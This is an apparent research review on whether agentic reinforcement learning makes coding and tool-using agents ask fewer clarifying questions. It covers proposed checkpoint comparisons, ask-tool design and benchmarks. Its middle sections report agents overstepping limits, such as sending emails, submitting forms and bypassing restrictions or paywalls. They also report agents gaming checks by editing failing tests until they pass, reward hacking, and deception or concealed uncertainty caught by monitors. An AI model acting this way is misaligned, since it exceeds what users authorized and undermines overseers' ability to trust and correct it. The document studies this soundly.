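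These experiments therefore count against the idea that reinforcement learning inherently makes agents ask fewer questions. They are compatible with the narrower claim that training discourages questions when asking them has no benefit during training.

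## Comparing open-weight agents before and after reinforcement learning

The most direct test would compare how often a released agent asks clarifying questions just before and just after its agentic reinforcement learning. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published comparison like this, but several developers have released checkpoints that would allow one. Researchers have used some of these checkpoints to study other behaviors.

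### What the open releases allow

The largest before-and-after study of a coding agent is Mehta, Ritchie and Chen's *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026). They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 coding tasks. The model's success rate on one benchmark of new software features rose from 31.0% to 43.4%, and its typical run became about a third shorter. The study didn't measure how often the model asked clarifying questions. The shorter runs aren't evidence that it asked fewer, because the requests spelled out their requirements in detail and left little to ask about.

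The reward in that study also shows how a scoring rule can change the value of asking a question. The agent's reward was the share of hidden tests it passed, or zero if it broke existing features. In one task, the original model overlooked a requirement and passed 121 of 137 tests. If the request had omitted that requirement and a user could have supplied it, asking would have added about 0.12 to the reward, compared with 1 under an all-or-nothing rule. Partial credit therefore reduces how much reward an agent loses by guessing wrong. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a harsher rule for tool use, in which a side effect that nobody requested cuts the reward to zero or below, so guessing puts more of the reward at risk.

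These are the main open releases that could support a comparison of ask rates:

| Release | Available stages | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-STAR (1.5B, 3B and 7B) | Before and after agentic training | Small models trained for tool use |
| SkillRL (7B) | Before and after agentic training | Small model, tested in a simulated household |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | Fine-tuning, preference training and many steps of RLVR | Mostly RLVR, not long tasks with tools |
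| OLMo 2 (1B) | RLVR checkpoints every 200 steps | Very small, and not an agent |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Base and final models | All later training falls between them |

Agent-STAR and SkillRL, both built on Qwen models, fit the question best. Comparing the "Think" and "Instruct" versions of OLMo 3 would be a mistake, because a difference between them could come from the examples of calling tools in Instruct's fine-tuning. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Instruct starts from an early Think checkpoint but then goes through its own fine-tuning, which includes those examples.

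A pipeline from Amazon would better separate the effects of each training stage. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages, including separate stages for general agent work, coding and search, with training on human preferences last. The paper compares each stage with the checkpoint before it on task success, but not on how often the model asks questions. Another team could follow the published recipe and measure the ask rate at the same points. If the rate fell during the coding stage, the most likely cause would be the reward for finished tasks, and if it fell only in the last stage, it would be the preference training.

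### A design that isolates the effect

The comparison needs two checkpoints separated only by agentic reinforcement learning, a single harness, and a complete and a vague version of each task. *Asking What Matters* describes one way to make the vague versions. A model removes details from a real bug report, lists what is now missing, and turns each gap into a question. A filter then discards any question that mentions something named only in the full report, since someone who had read only the vague report couldn't have asked it.

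Each checkpoint would attempt the vague tasks under three conditions:

- with no way to reach a user, which measures how often it guesses correctly,
- with an ask-user tool but no encouragement to use it, which measures its default, and
- with the tool and an instruction to ask about anything important, which measures what it can do when invited.

Researchers would also need a fixed rule for what counts as a question. Huang and colleagues' *AM-Bench* counts a request even if the agent carries on without a reply, and excludes private reasoning, rhetorical questions and offers of further work. This comparison would also need a separate count of requests for approval. Pu and colleagues' categories would help describe over-asking on complete tasks, since they distinguish repeated questions from questions about details already in the prompt.

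*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) warns that comparisons between released stages don't isolate the training objective, because the data and the amount of training change too. This applies even to adjacent checkpoints, so the comparison needs a control. Starting from the earlier checkpoint, researchers would train one copy with nobody to answer its questions and another, for the same number of steps, with a simulated user who answers. Both copies would get the same mix of vague and complete tasks and the same outcome reward. If only the copy without a user stopped asking, the missing answers would be the likely cause. A third copy, trained without a user on complete tasks alone, would show what happens under more usual training conditions.

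Outside teams can rerun a developer's training closely enough to make this comparison realistic. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) repeated the preference-training stage of OLMo 2's smallest model twice, and both runs moved the weights a distance within 1% of the original run's. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the RLVR stages of a larger OLMo 2 model with the developer's commands. Weight changes of the same size can produce different behavior, so each arm should include several training runs.

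The test should also cover checkpoints in the middle of training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave 16 checkpoints of OLMo 3 the same 76 prompts and counted replies that contained reasoning about things like evading shutdown or hiding bad behavior. The rate was 25.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.1% at step 200 of RLVR and 11.8% at the end. Reinforcement learning would therefore seem to increase this behavior if the test stopped at step 200, but to reduce it if the test included only the final model. The search agent that Sun and colleagues trained stopped searching within one 100-step interval, so the rate of clarifying questions could change just as abruptly.

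### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose the ask rate on vague tasks falls from 40% to 30%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change and at most a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. If each checkpoint gets its own separate set of tasks, the number needed per checkpoint is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353.

Here 1.96 sets the 5% limit and 0.84 the 80% chance. A slightly different standard formula gives 356, so the answer is roughly 355.

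Most of the benchmarks are smaller than that. With the 300 tasks in *HIL-BENCH*, the chance of detecting the drop would be about 73%. With the 100 tasks in Li and colleagues' *SWE-Clar*, it would be about 32%.

Giving both checkpoints the same tasks usually reduces the number needed, because some tasks prompt questions from almost any model and others from almost none. Only the tasks where the two checkpoints behave differently affect the result. If d is the share of such tasks, the number needed is about

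n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − 0.01))² / 0.01.

If the checkpoints' decisions were unrelated, they would differ on 46% of tasks and the test would need about 360 tasks, as many as without pairing. If they differ on 20%, with the later checkpoint no longer asking on 15% of tasks and starting to ask on 5%, about 155 tasks are enough. A figure near 20% is plausible because Alparslan and colleagues found that 16 of their 76 prompts (21%) changed category between supervised fine-tuning and the final model. If the two sets of replies were unrelated, 31% would be expected to change.

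Running a task three times gives a better estimate of how often a model asks on it, but the three runs don't count as independent tasks, and neither do three vague versions of the same task. Showing that asking fell further on vague tasks than on complete ones takes more data than showing only that it fell. If the rate of asking on complete tasks stayed at 10%, an unpaired test would need about 495 tasks of each kind.

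All these numbers measure the difference between two particular checkpoints. Even testing them on a thousand tasks wouldn't show whether training with a different random seed would have had the same effect.

### Handing over an unfinished task

An overall ask rate can also mislead because training changes how far an agent gets. In a long task, a gap in the instructions may become visible only after some work, and an agent that gives up early never reaches it. Suppose the earlier checkpoint reaches the gap in 40% of tasks and asks about it in half of those, while the later one reaches it in 80% and asks in a quarter of those. Both ask in 20% of tasks, but the later checkpoint is half as likely to ask when it reaches the gap.

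Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, developed a method for a similar problem with task success. They let one checkpoint start a task and another finish it. In the simulated household ALFWorld, they used SkillRL's model from before reinforcement learning (the earlier version) and after it (the later version). The handover came when the task was exactly two actions from completion, and both versions continued from identical copies of that situation. Runs that never got that far counted as failures. These are the success rates in rooms that the models hadn't trained in:

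| Who starts | Earlier version finishes | Later version finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 5.8% | 12.5% |
| Later version | 48.3% | 79.2% |

After reinforcement learning, the model reached the handover point in 82.5% of runs, up from 13.3% before. Starting from the same 115 situations, it finished 95.7% of the tasks, up from 56.5%.

Across all runs, having the later version finish instead of the earlier one raised success by 7 points when the earlier version had started and by 31 points when the later version had. Among only the runs that reached the handover point, the order is reversed, with gains of 50 and 37 points. Those runs aren't a fair sample, because the earlier version reached that point only 16 times, perhaps on easier tasks.

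The handover should come just after an agent uncovers a gap, for instance by finding two matching shirts in the order history. Both checkpoints would continue from there, and researchers would compare how often each asks. They could also estimate the value of asking at that point for each checkpoint, as Huang and colleagues do in *CLEAT*, to see whether the later one asks less because an answer helps it less.

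A drawback of this method is that the second agent inherits a record of the first one's actions and messages, and a model that sees a long record without questions may continue without asking any. Researchers should therefore test handovers in both directions and include runs in which each checkpoint continues its own work.

### What the possible results would mean

The competing explanations predict different combinations of results:

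| Result on vague tasks after agentic training | Most likely reading | Check before accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer questions, equal success | The agent infers more of what users mean | Success without a user should have risen on the same tasks |
| Fewer questions, more silent failures | Training discouraged useful questions | The copy trained with an answering user should not show the same drop |
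| Fewer questions by default, but no difference when invited | The ability survives and training changed the default | The invitation should not push both checkpoints close to 100% |
| No change | The cause is an earlier stage, users' preferences or the harness | The earlier checkpoint must ask often enough for a drop to be visible |

After reinforcement learning, an agent might drop questions both on tasks where it now guesses well and on some where it doesn't, so the comparison needs separate results for tasks where guessing almost never works. If the agent asks fewer questions on those tasks but succeeds just as often, that would suggest the questions it dropped weren't helping.

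A finding of no change would not rule out a modest drop. If both checkpoints asked questions on 40% of 355 separate tasks, the data would still be compatible with a fall of about seven points. If both copies in the training experiment asked fewer questions, whether or not a user had answered their questions, the cause would have to be something they shared, such as the task format. In the Tülu 3 results, the sharpest drop in admitting missing facts came during supervised fine-tuning, which is a reason to include that stage in the comparison as well.

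A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could also show whether an agent that asks no questions has stopped detecting missing requirements or only stopped asking about them. It could be run on each checkpoint's internal activity just before the agent acts. *Decodable In-Context State* used a similar probe on a version of OLMo 3 over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling certain information from its context fell from 59% to 51%, but the probe showed no clear decline, so the information may still have been there even though the model used it less.

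### Whether open models can stand in for frontier models

Even a well-run test on open models might miss effects of the training used for the best commercial agents. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) found a trait that open training recipes didn't reproduce. The study asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as what to name a cat, and compared a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") with one that invites agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). Older models tended to agree slightly more with the "right?" version, while newer ones agreed less. The effect went from +4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5.

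Parikh then tested the training stages of Tülu 3, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and two OLMo models. None of the four showed detectable resistance to "right?" at any stage, and the effects ranged from −3 to +16 points. The frontier developers may use a training step that these recipes lack, but the data don't show which one. Open and frontier models did share one pattern, since nearly all 106 models agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". In all four open pipelines, this pattern was absent from the base model and present after later training.

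If models from several open pipelines asked fewer clarifying questions after agentic reinforcement learning, that would be good evidence that such training can cause the drop. Finding no drop would be weaker evidence about Claude or GPT, because their developers may use different rewards, far more training or simulated users.

The study also shows how much the wording of a baseline matters. With the neutral question above, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed 24% of the time, and adding "right?" lowered this by 19 points. When the prompt named both cats, the model agreed with the neutral question only 2% of the time, so "right?" could lower the rate by at most two points. When the prompt asked "Should I go with Luna?", the drop was 51 points. Ask rates have the same problem, since a prompt would hide any effect of training if the earlier checkpoint almost never asked questions in response to it. Researchers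 should choose several neutral prompts in advance and report the results for each, because picking one afterwards could make the same two checkpoints look very different or almost identical.

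## What developers' reports of unrequested actions show

Developers rarely release checkpoints of their best commercial models, but they publish accounts of agents doing things nobody asked for. They can also inspect the training that produced those agents, so their explanations are worth taking seriously. Some unrequested actions happen because an agent didn't ask a clarifying question. For example, an agent might send an email when it isn't clear whether the user wants it sent or only drafted. Others happen when an agent understands the request but goes beyond it to get the task done.

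### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed assessment of misalignment risks. Developers have published more cases of unrequested actions since then, perhaps partly because they now look for them.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* (2026), the model sent emails without permission and took risky actions in coding tasks when pushed to optimize for its goals. Asking "Shall I send this?" would have prevented the emails, provided the agent respected the answer. But that question asks for permission rather than clarification, since the agent may have known what the email was for.

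Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers four kinds of action. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and left out many details to protect the organizations involved.

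A Korean summary on the developer forum PyTorchKR (2026) adds that the agents were doing ordinary work, such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data. Anthropic attributes most cases to "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task as given. Anthropic also thinks clearer instructions about the target and the permitted actions might have prevented some failures.

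Claude could have asked the user about those missing limits before acting. It could have asked whether the user wanted the form sent, and whether to pay for the data, look elsewhere or leave it out. But many evaluations have no user to answer, so in some cases the only alternative to a workaround may have been to give up.

The most serious reports concern security tests in which models acted on real systems outside the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in 9 of the UK AI Security Institute's 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5.

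AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a monitor that checks tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's own coding agents for unrequested actions. The most common problems include deception, concealed uncertainty and getting around restrictions. An agent that conceals its uncertainty has missed an obvious chance to ask a question, although it may be unsure about its own code rather than about what the user wants.

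### How often agents overstep in independent tests

Two research groups have measured overstepping, and they define it differently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, write down the limits of each task in an "authorization contract",

A = (I, C, O),

where I is the user's instruction, C is the set of criteria for completing the task, and O is the set of actions that would exceed the instruction. An agent oversteps if it takes any action in O, even if it completes the task and harms nobody. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes a few promotional emails. The user loses nothing important, but had asked only for suggestions.

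Researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of overstepping and tested four models on them, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, effort and harness. The rate was almost the same, 19.1%, in runs where the agent completed the task, so completion was not evidence that the agent had stayed within its limits.

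| Comparison | Overstepped | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% (did) | 21.6% (did not) |
| Pressure to overstep was ordinary or malicious | 23.5% (ordinary) | 17.6% (malicious) |
| Overstepping would do direct harm, or would not | 17.9% (would) | 20.8% (would not) |
| Reasoning effort was low or high | 19.3% (low) | 19.1% (high) |

The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. The gap between agents that consulted the user and those that didn't is more relevant here, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort and subject area. Consulting could plausibly explain the gap, because the simulated user refused any proposal that exceeded the instruction. But the researchers didn't assign agents to consult or not, so some tasks may have prompted agents both to check with the user and to take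 more care.

Even if consulting the user caused the whole difference in overstep rates, it would prevent only some of the oversteps. Agents consulted the user in 31.8% of runs and overstepped in 14.0% of those. If the other runs had overstepped at the same rate, the overall rate would have fallen from 19.2% to 14.0%, leaving nearly three-quarters of the oversteps. These figures also imply that almost a quarter of the runs with an overstep already included a consultation. In those runs, the agent may have asked about something else or gone ahead after a refusal.

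Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, use a stricter definition that needs no judge. They compare the tools an agent calls with the smallest set that would satisfy the literal request:

scope inflation = (tools called) ÷ (tools needed).

A request to check a bank balance requires one tool call. If the agent also retrieves the transaction history and card details, its ratio of tools called to tools needed is 3. Across seven models, average ratios ranged from 1.18 to 2.39. The researchers wrote a precise, a moderate and a vague version of each request, all requiring the same tools. Agents made almost no extra calls on the precise versions, but on the vague ones they called about 2.7 times as many tools as necessary.

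Human annotators judged 340 of the extra calls. On precise requests, they considered 93.3% unwanted and none wanted. On vague requests, which are the closest match to an underspecified task, they considered 63.9% unwanted, 15.6% wanted, and the rest neutral. Some of the apparent overstepping was therefore a good guess about what the user would ask for next.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues explain the extra calls with a simple decision rule. Let θ be the chance that a tool is needed, c⁻ the cost of leaving out a needed tool, and c⁺ the cost of calling an unneeded one. The agent should call the tool if θ is greater than

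τ = c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺).

If failing to call a needed tool is nine times as bad as making an unneeded call, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. An outcome reward would push this threshold close to zero, since it wouldn't penalize the agent for looking at too much of the user's data. That fits the training explanation, but the researchers offer the rule as an interpretation and didn't compare models before and after training.

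A prompt that encouraged clarification lowered the average ratio to 1.09, from about 1.72 with the standard prompt. Much of this drop could come from the scoring, because an agent that asked a question made no tool calls and so got a ratio of zero. For example, if a fifth of all runs ended in a question, and those were all vague requests that would otherwise have averaged 2.7, the overall average would fall to 1.18 with no other change. Nobody answered the questions, so the test doesn't show whether agents would have called fewer tools after getting an answer.

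### Misreading, forgetting and persistence

An agent may fail to ask a clarifying question because it has misread the request. Drew Breunig, a developer who writes about AI, gives an example in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026). While running machine learning experiments with Claude, he would make an offhand remark or note a question for later, and Claude would change several variables in the next run without telling him. He then had to find the changes and rerun the experiment. Claude would have avoided the problem by asking, "Should I change this now?"

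Breunig blames proactivity combined with strict instruction following. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed the problem, which suggests that the agent had misunderstood how he wanted to work rather than ignored a limit it had been given. He also thinks models now make assumptions because users complain when models check in too often.

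Forgotten instructions need a different remedy. If a user says at the start of a long session not to contact customers, and the agent emails one three hours later, the user had already told the agent what it needed to know. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that better memory for instructions could make incidents less frequent, but he thinks the more basic problem is that models will do things they shouldn't to complete an assigned task.

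Persistence is easier to study in a controlled test. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 544 tasks. Each task came with three tools with limited access and three with broader access than the task required. To look up a meeting, for example, an agent might choose between a calendar reader and a tool that could also open emails and files. Any of the tools could do the job, but the ones with limited access returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection.

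GPT-5.2 chose a tool with broader access immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35, even though a third limited tool was still available. About nine in ten of its unnecessary choices therefore came after an error. The request had no gap for the agent to ask about, but the agent could have reported the errors and asked how to proceed.

If training discourages questions, agents should overstep more where limits are unclear. If it encourages persistence, they should also overstep where limits are clear but get in the way. Anthropic's account of its October cases fits persistence better, though its comment about clearer instructions suggests that unclear limits contributed too.

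A user's answer doesn't always change what a persistent agent does. Anthropic reran parts of its security incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when it saw signs that an action was unauthorized, while Claude Mythos 5 barely changed its behavior until the evidence was unambiguous. A user's reply might therefore have stopped Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 would probably have needed a very explicit one.

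### What developers say about training

OpenAI and Anthropic have both linked unrequested actions to reinforcement learning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an OpenAI training run in which agents increasingly learned to use unintended methods when their proper tools were missing or broken. Some of these attempts earned rewards, which OpenAI says can reinforce the behavior.

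The earlier reasoning about rewards predicts this. If a training task can't be finished as intended, a workaround that rarely succeeds still gets more reward on average than a question nobody will answer.

Such tasks seem to be fairly common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a roughly month-long freeze in April on changes to the company's training environments (the tasks, tools and scoring that a model trains with). The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat. Anthropic says that environments that allow or require cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior.

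Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew or suspected were open to cheating. In simulations, the trained model would take potentially harmful actions to complete its tasks. The same model before this training didn't behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This before-and-after comparison, which most incident reports lack, is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make an agent overstep.

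But Anthropic chose the environments because they were faulty. Working environments might not have the same effect, even if they reward only finished tasks and give the model nobody to ask. The company also doesn't report whether the model asked fewer questions after training, so the experiment is stronger evidence that training is linked to overstepping than that it is linked to asking less.

The reward argument assumes that habits spread from the tasks that teach them to other tasks, and another of Anthropic's observations gives this some support. During training, Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic thinks the model learned this from other tasks whose prompts included a reviewer. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared, losing three days of training, and changed the environments. A habit of never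 asking clarifying questions could spread from fully specified tasks to vague ones in the same way.

In a September 2026 analysis, Anthropic looked for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify continuing. This behavior contributes to overstepping. Anthropic found examples during reinforcement learning, but they didn't become more common as training went on, and it couldn't identify a single root cause. Biased reasoning therefore doesn't seem to come directly from the rewards used in that training.

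Supporters of the training explanation can reply that these attributions are well informed. Both companies can see rewards, transcripts and checkpoints that outsiders can't, and admitting that they rewarded bad behavior isn't flattering. Their accounts are more persuasive because the two competitors independently describe training that rewarded improper ways of finishing tasks. Together, the accounts strongly support the claim that some rewards encourage persistence.

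These accounts are limited evidence, though. Developers have some reason to blame faulty environments, which they can repair without changing their whole approach. Anthropic also says that cheating in training isn't the only cause of its incidents. Neither company says in these accounts that training made its agents ask fewer clarifying questions.

Developers also change their minds. In July, Anthropic described its security incidents as closer to operational failures, relying partly on what the models had written about their beliefs. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. Breunig similarly says that a model asked to explain itself may mention a useful detail from earlier in the session, but will usually apologize even if its choice was good.

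### Selected cases and missing denominators

A collection of incidents can't show how often agents overstep, because it includes only cases that someone noticed and reported. AI News reports that OpenAI's monitor found every incident staff had raised and others they had missed. Cases where an agent guessed what the user wanted and happened to be right are even less likely to be included.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from an organization that evaluates AI models, includes only cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of its 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. This criterion excludes honest misunderstandings, which a clarifying question would be most likely to prevent. The catalogue could therefore make persistence look like a more common cause of unrequested actions than it is.

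Rates from everyday use look very different from those in benchmarks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model outputs). Ten million completions could still include up to 1,000 such attempts. If a long task takes 100 completions and each has a 0.01% chance of including an attempt, about 1% of such tasks will include at least one.

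This is still far below the 19.2% that Zhang, Li and colleagues measured, but the figures aren't comparable. Their tasks recreate situations in which an agent had already overstepped, while most everyday tasks give an agent little reason to overstep. They also counted only the forbidden actions listed for each task, so their figure leaves out any others. Neither figure shows whether agents overstep more after agentic reinforcement learning than before it.

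*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools for investigators. These records could help explain why an agent took an unrequested action. If the log shows that the agent considered two readings of an instruction and picked one, a clarifying question would probably have helped. Forgetting is more likely if an early instruction was no longer in the model's context. To identify training as the cause, investigators would also need to run an earlier checkpoint in the same situation.

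### Improvements between model versions

Some newer models overstep less often. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that the final version of Claude Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time on one test, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. In coding sessions where the test supplied part of the model's output in advance, Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18 to 25% of the time, while Opus 4.6 did so 40 to 48% of the time.

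The improvement hasn't been steady. Anthropic found that the later Claude Mythos 5 performed unusually badly on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning. In a simulation based on one of Anthropic's security incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so they could behave better or worse on real tasks.

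Anthropic thinks changes to its reinforcement learning and alignment training produced the improvement. In an experiment, adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Yang and colleagues also reduced overstepping with further training, which taught agents to prefer tools with limited access and use broader ones only when necessary. The agents then used the broader tools unnecessarily much less often and largely kept their general abilities.

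So the effect of training on overstepping depends on what the training rewards, as it did for abstention. Neither of these remedies required agents to ask more questions. An agent can overstep less by stopping, choosing a narrower tool or reporting that it can't finish, so a fall in unrequested actions doesn't mean it has started asking users what they want.

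## Whether ask-user tools and plan approval reverse the pattern

Since October 2025, the companies behind the main coding agents have built ways for agents to question the user during a task. Some have also changed defaults and prompts so that agents stop less often. Both changes can affect how often an agent asks questions without changing its weights.

### Question tools and plan modes

A question in an ordinary reply usually ends the agent's turn, while a question tool only pauses the work until an answer arrives.

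Claude Code got its question tool on October 18, 2025, according to a copy of the release notes at Claude Fast. The same release made Claude ask questions more often in plan mode, in which the agent explores the code and proposes a plan before it edits anything. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes two earlier designs that failed. In one, Claude had to submit its questions with the plan, which confused Claude because an answer could contradict the plan. In the other, Claude had to write questions in a special text format, which it didn't follow reliably. The design that worked is a separate tool that sends up to four multiple-choice questions and stops the agent until the user answers.

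Other companies have built similar features. GitHub (2026) added a plan mode and an ask-user tool to its command-line agent in January. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* presents its ask-user tool as an alternative to guessing what the user wants. Cursor's *CLI Agent Modes and Cloud Handoff* describes a plan mode that asks clarifying questions to refine the plan. The user normally has to switch plan mode on, for instance by typing "/plan" in Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

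What happens without that switch depends on the default. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 describes these modes for Claude Code, among others:

| Mode | Actions that need approval | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Edits wait until the user approves the plan | Especially common |
| Manual | Claude asks before most edits and commands | Available |
| Auto (the default) | A second model reviews them | Discouraged |
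| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses them automatically | Question tool blocked |

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for most individual and team plans on August 14, and later for the rest. The mode replaces permission prompts and also "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", so users who keep the default settings get an agent that has a question tool but is instructed to avoid using it. Claude still asks if the user's prompt explicitly relies on questions.

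For a while, Claude Code also carried on if nobody answered a question before a timer ran out. Thariq Shihipar, the Anthropic engineer who made the tool, explained that questions had been blocking long jobs unexpectedly. One user described leaving a job to run for hours and returning to find that Claude had stopped early on to ask something. Other users objected strongly to an agent that went ahead without them, and in July 2026 Anthropic made the timer optional. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026) describes a similar feature in Codex, where plan-mode questions resolve automatically after 60 seconds. An agent that times out has asked a question but still ends up guessing, so its ask rate would overstate how much it learned from the user.

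### One request in two modes

Suppose a user wants an export button on a web page of sales reports. In Claude Code's plan mode, the session might go like this:

1. The user types "/plan Add an export button to the reports page".
2. Claude reads the code and runs commands to explore it, normally without being able to edit the source files.
3. The code doesn't settle which file format to use, so Claude calls the question tool and offers CSV or Excel. It waits until the user picks CSV.
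4. Claude presents a plan. The user can approve it and switch to auto mode, approve it but review each edit, or keep planning.
5. After approval, Claude leaves plan mode and starts to write the feature.

If the user makes the same request in auto mode, Claude may well choose a format itself and build the button. Even in the planned session, Claude is again nudged away from asking questions if the user picks auto mode at step 5. It might then discover, halfway through the work, that some reports contain customers' addresses. It could still ask whether to export them, but its instructions now favour deciding alone.

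### Instructions that tell agents to carry on

OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.3-Codex recommends a system prompt that includes the instruction "do not end your turn with clarifications unless truly blocked". OpenAI tells the agent to make reasonable assumptions about missing details instead. The agent is to end with a targeted question if it is blocked, and to stop and ask if it notices unexpected changes in the files.

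OpenAI says it optimized this prompt against internal evaluations for qualities including correctness, completeness and "bias for action". It advises developers to increase the agent's autonomy further when they run evaluations, but adds that "in actual usage more clarification may be desirable". Evaluations may therefore discourage questions even without reinforcement learning. If nobody answers questions in an evaluation, a prompt that leads the agent to guess will score better than one that leads it to ask. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring prompt then gets an agent that guesses, for much the same reason that an outcome reward would produce one. OpenAI doesn't say whether its own evaluations included a user, so this is only a possible explanation for the wording.

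The software can enforce the same preference. *Agent IDE*, a public fork of Codex, preserves the description of a change that limited the question tool to plan mode. An agent that called the tool in default mode would get a message that it was unavailable. The change also strengthened the default prompt, which instructed the agent to put execution first and work from assumptions. *Collaboration Style* (2026), a Codex prompt for well-specified tasks, likewise requires the agent to proceed without asking when the user has left something out.

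In *Let a Codex skill raise a modal*, a user on OpenAI's forum complained that an agent that didn't have the right number would edit a failing test until it passed. The agent could still ask in chat, but the user wanted the structured dialog that Codex already had in plan mode. According to the post, Codex was able to show this dialog outside plan mode but wasn't allowed to.

OpenAI has since worked on letting Codex ask questions without stopping work. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes test versions from September in which the agent posts a question and continues with other work while it waits. The user can answer later or skip the question. OpenAI also changed its instructions for GPT-6 Astra so that if the question tool is absent, the model should ask in the ordinary way and wait.

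Some agents can't ask the user questions. Vaughan (2026) points out in an earlier post, *The Silent Guessing Problem*, that Codex's non-interactive mode, which developers use for scheduled and automated jobs, doesn't allow them. Anthropic notes that subagents, to which Claude can delegate parts of a task, can't use its question tool either. As agents delegate more, subagents without the tool may do a growing share of the work.

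### When an answer is worth most

Plan mode encourages questions before the work starts, while Codex asks its asynchronous questions during it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* offers the best evidence on how much this timing matters. The researchers took 84 vague tasks from Pu and colleagues' *LHAW*, disabled the ask-user tool, and sent the agent the missing information at a chosen point, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They measured that point relative to the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions.

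The table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts. "Goal" means the agent didn't know exactly what to produce, and "input" means it didn't know which data or files to use.

| Tasks and missing information | Never told | Told at 10% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Tool use, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
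| Software repair, goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Software repair, input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On tool-use tasks, information about the goal added 38 points when it arrived at the 10% mark and almost nothing from halfway on. These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark came after the first or second action. Asking then is close to asking before the work starts, so this result favours plan mode.

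In software repair, even an answer at the 90% mark raised success by 25 points for goals and 12 for inputs, despite the warning in the paper's abstract that clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. A coding agent that finds a gap late should therefore still ask about it. Each row combines only 18 to 28 pairs of a model and a task, which is probably why some early answers appear to beat full instructions.

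The paper's theory helps to explain both results. It sets a limit on the value of an answer at time t:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t)).

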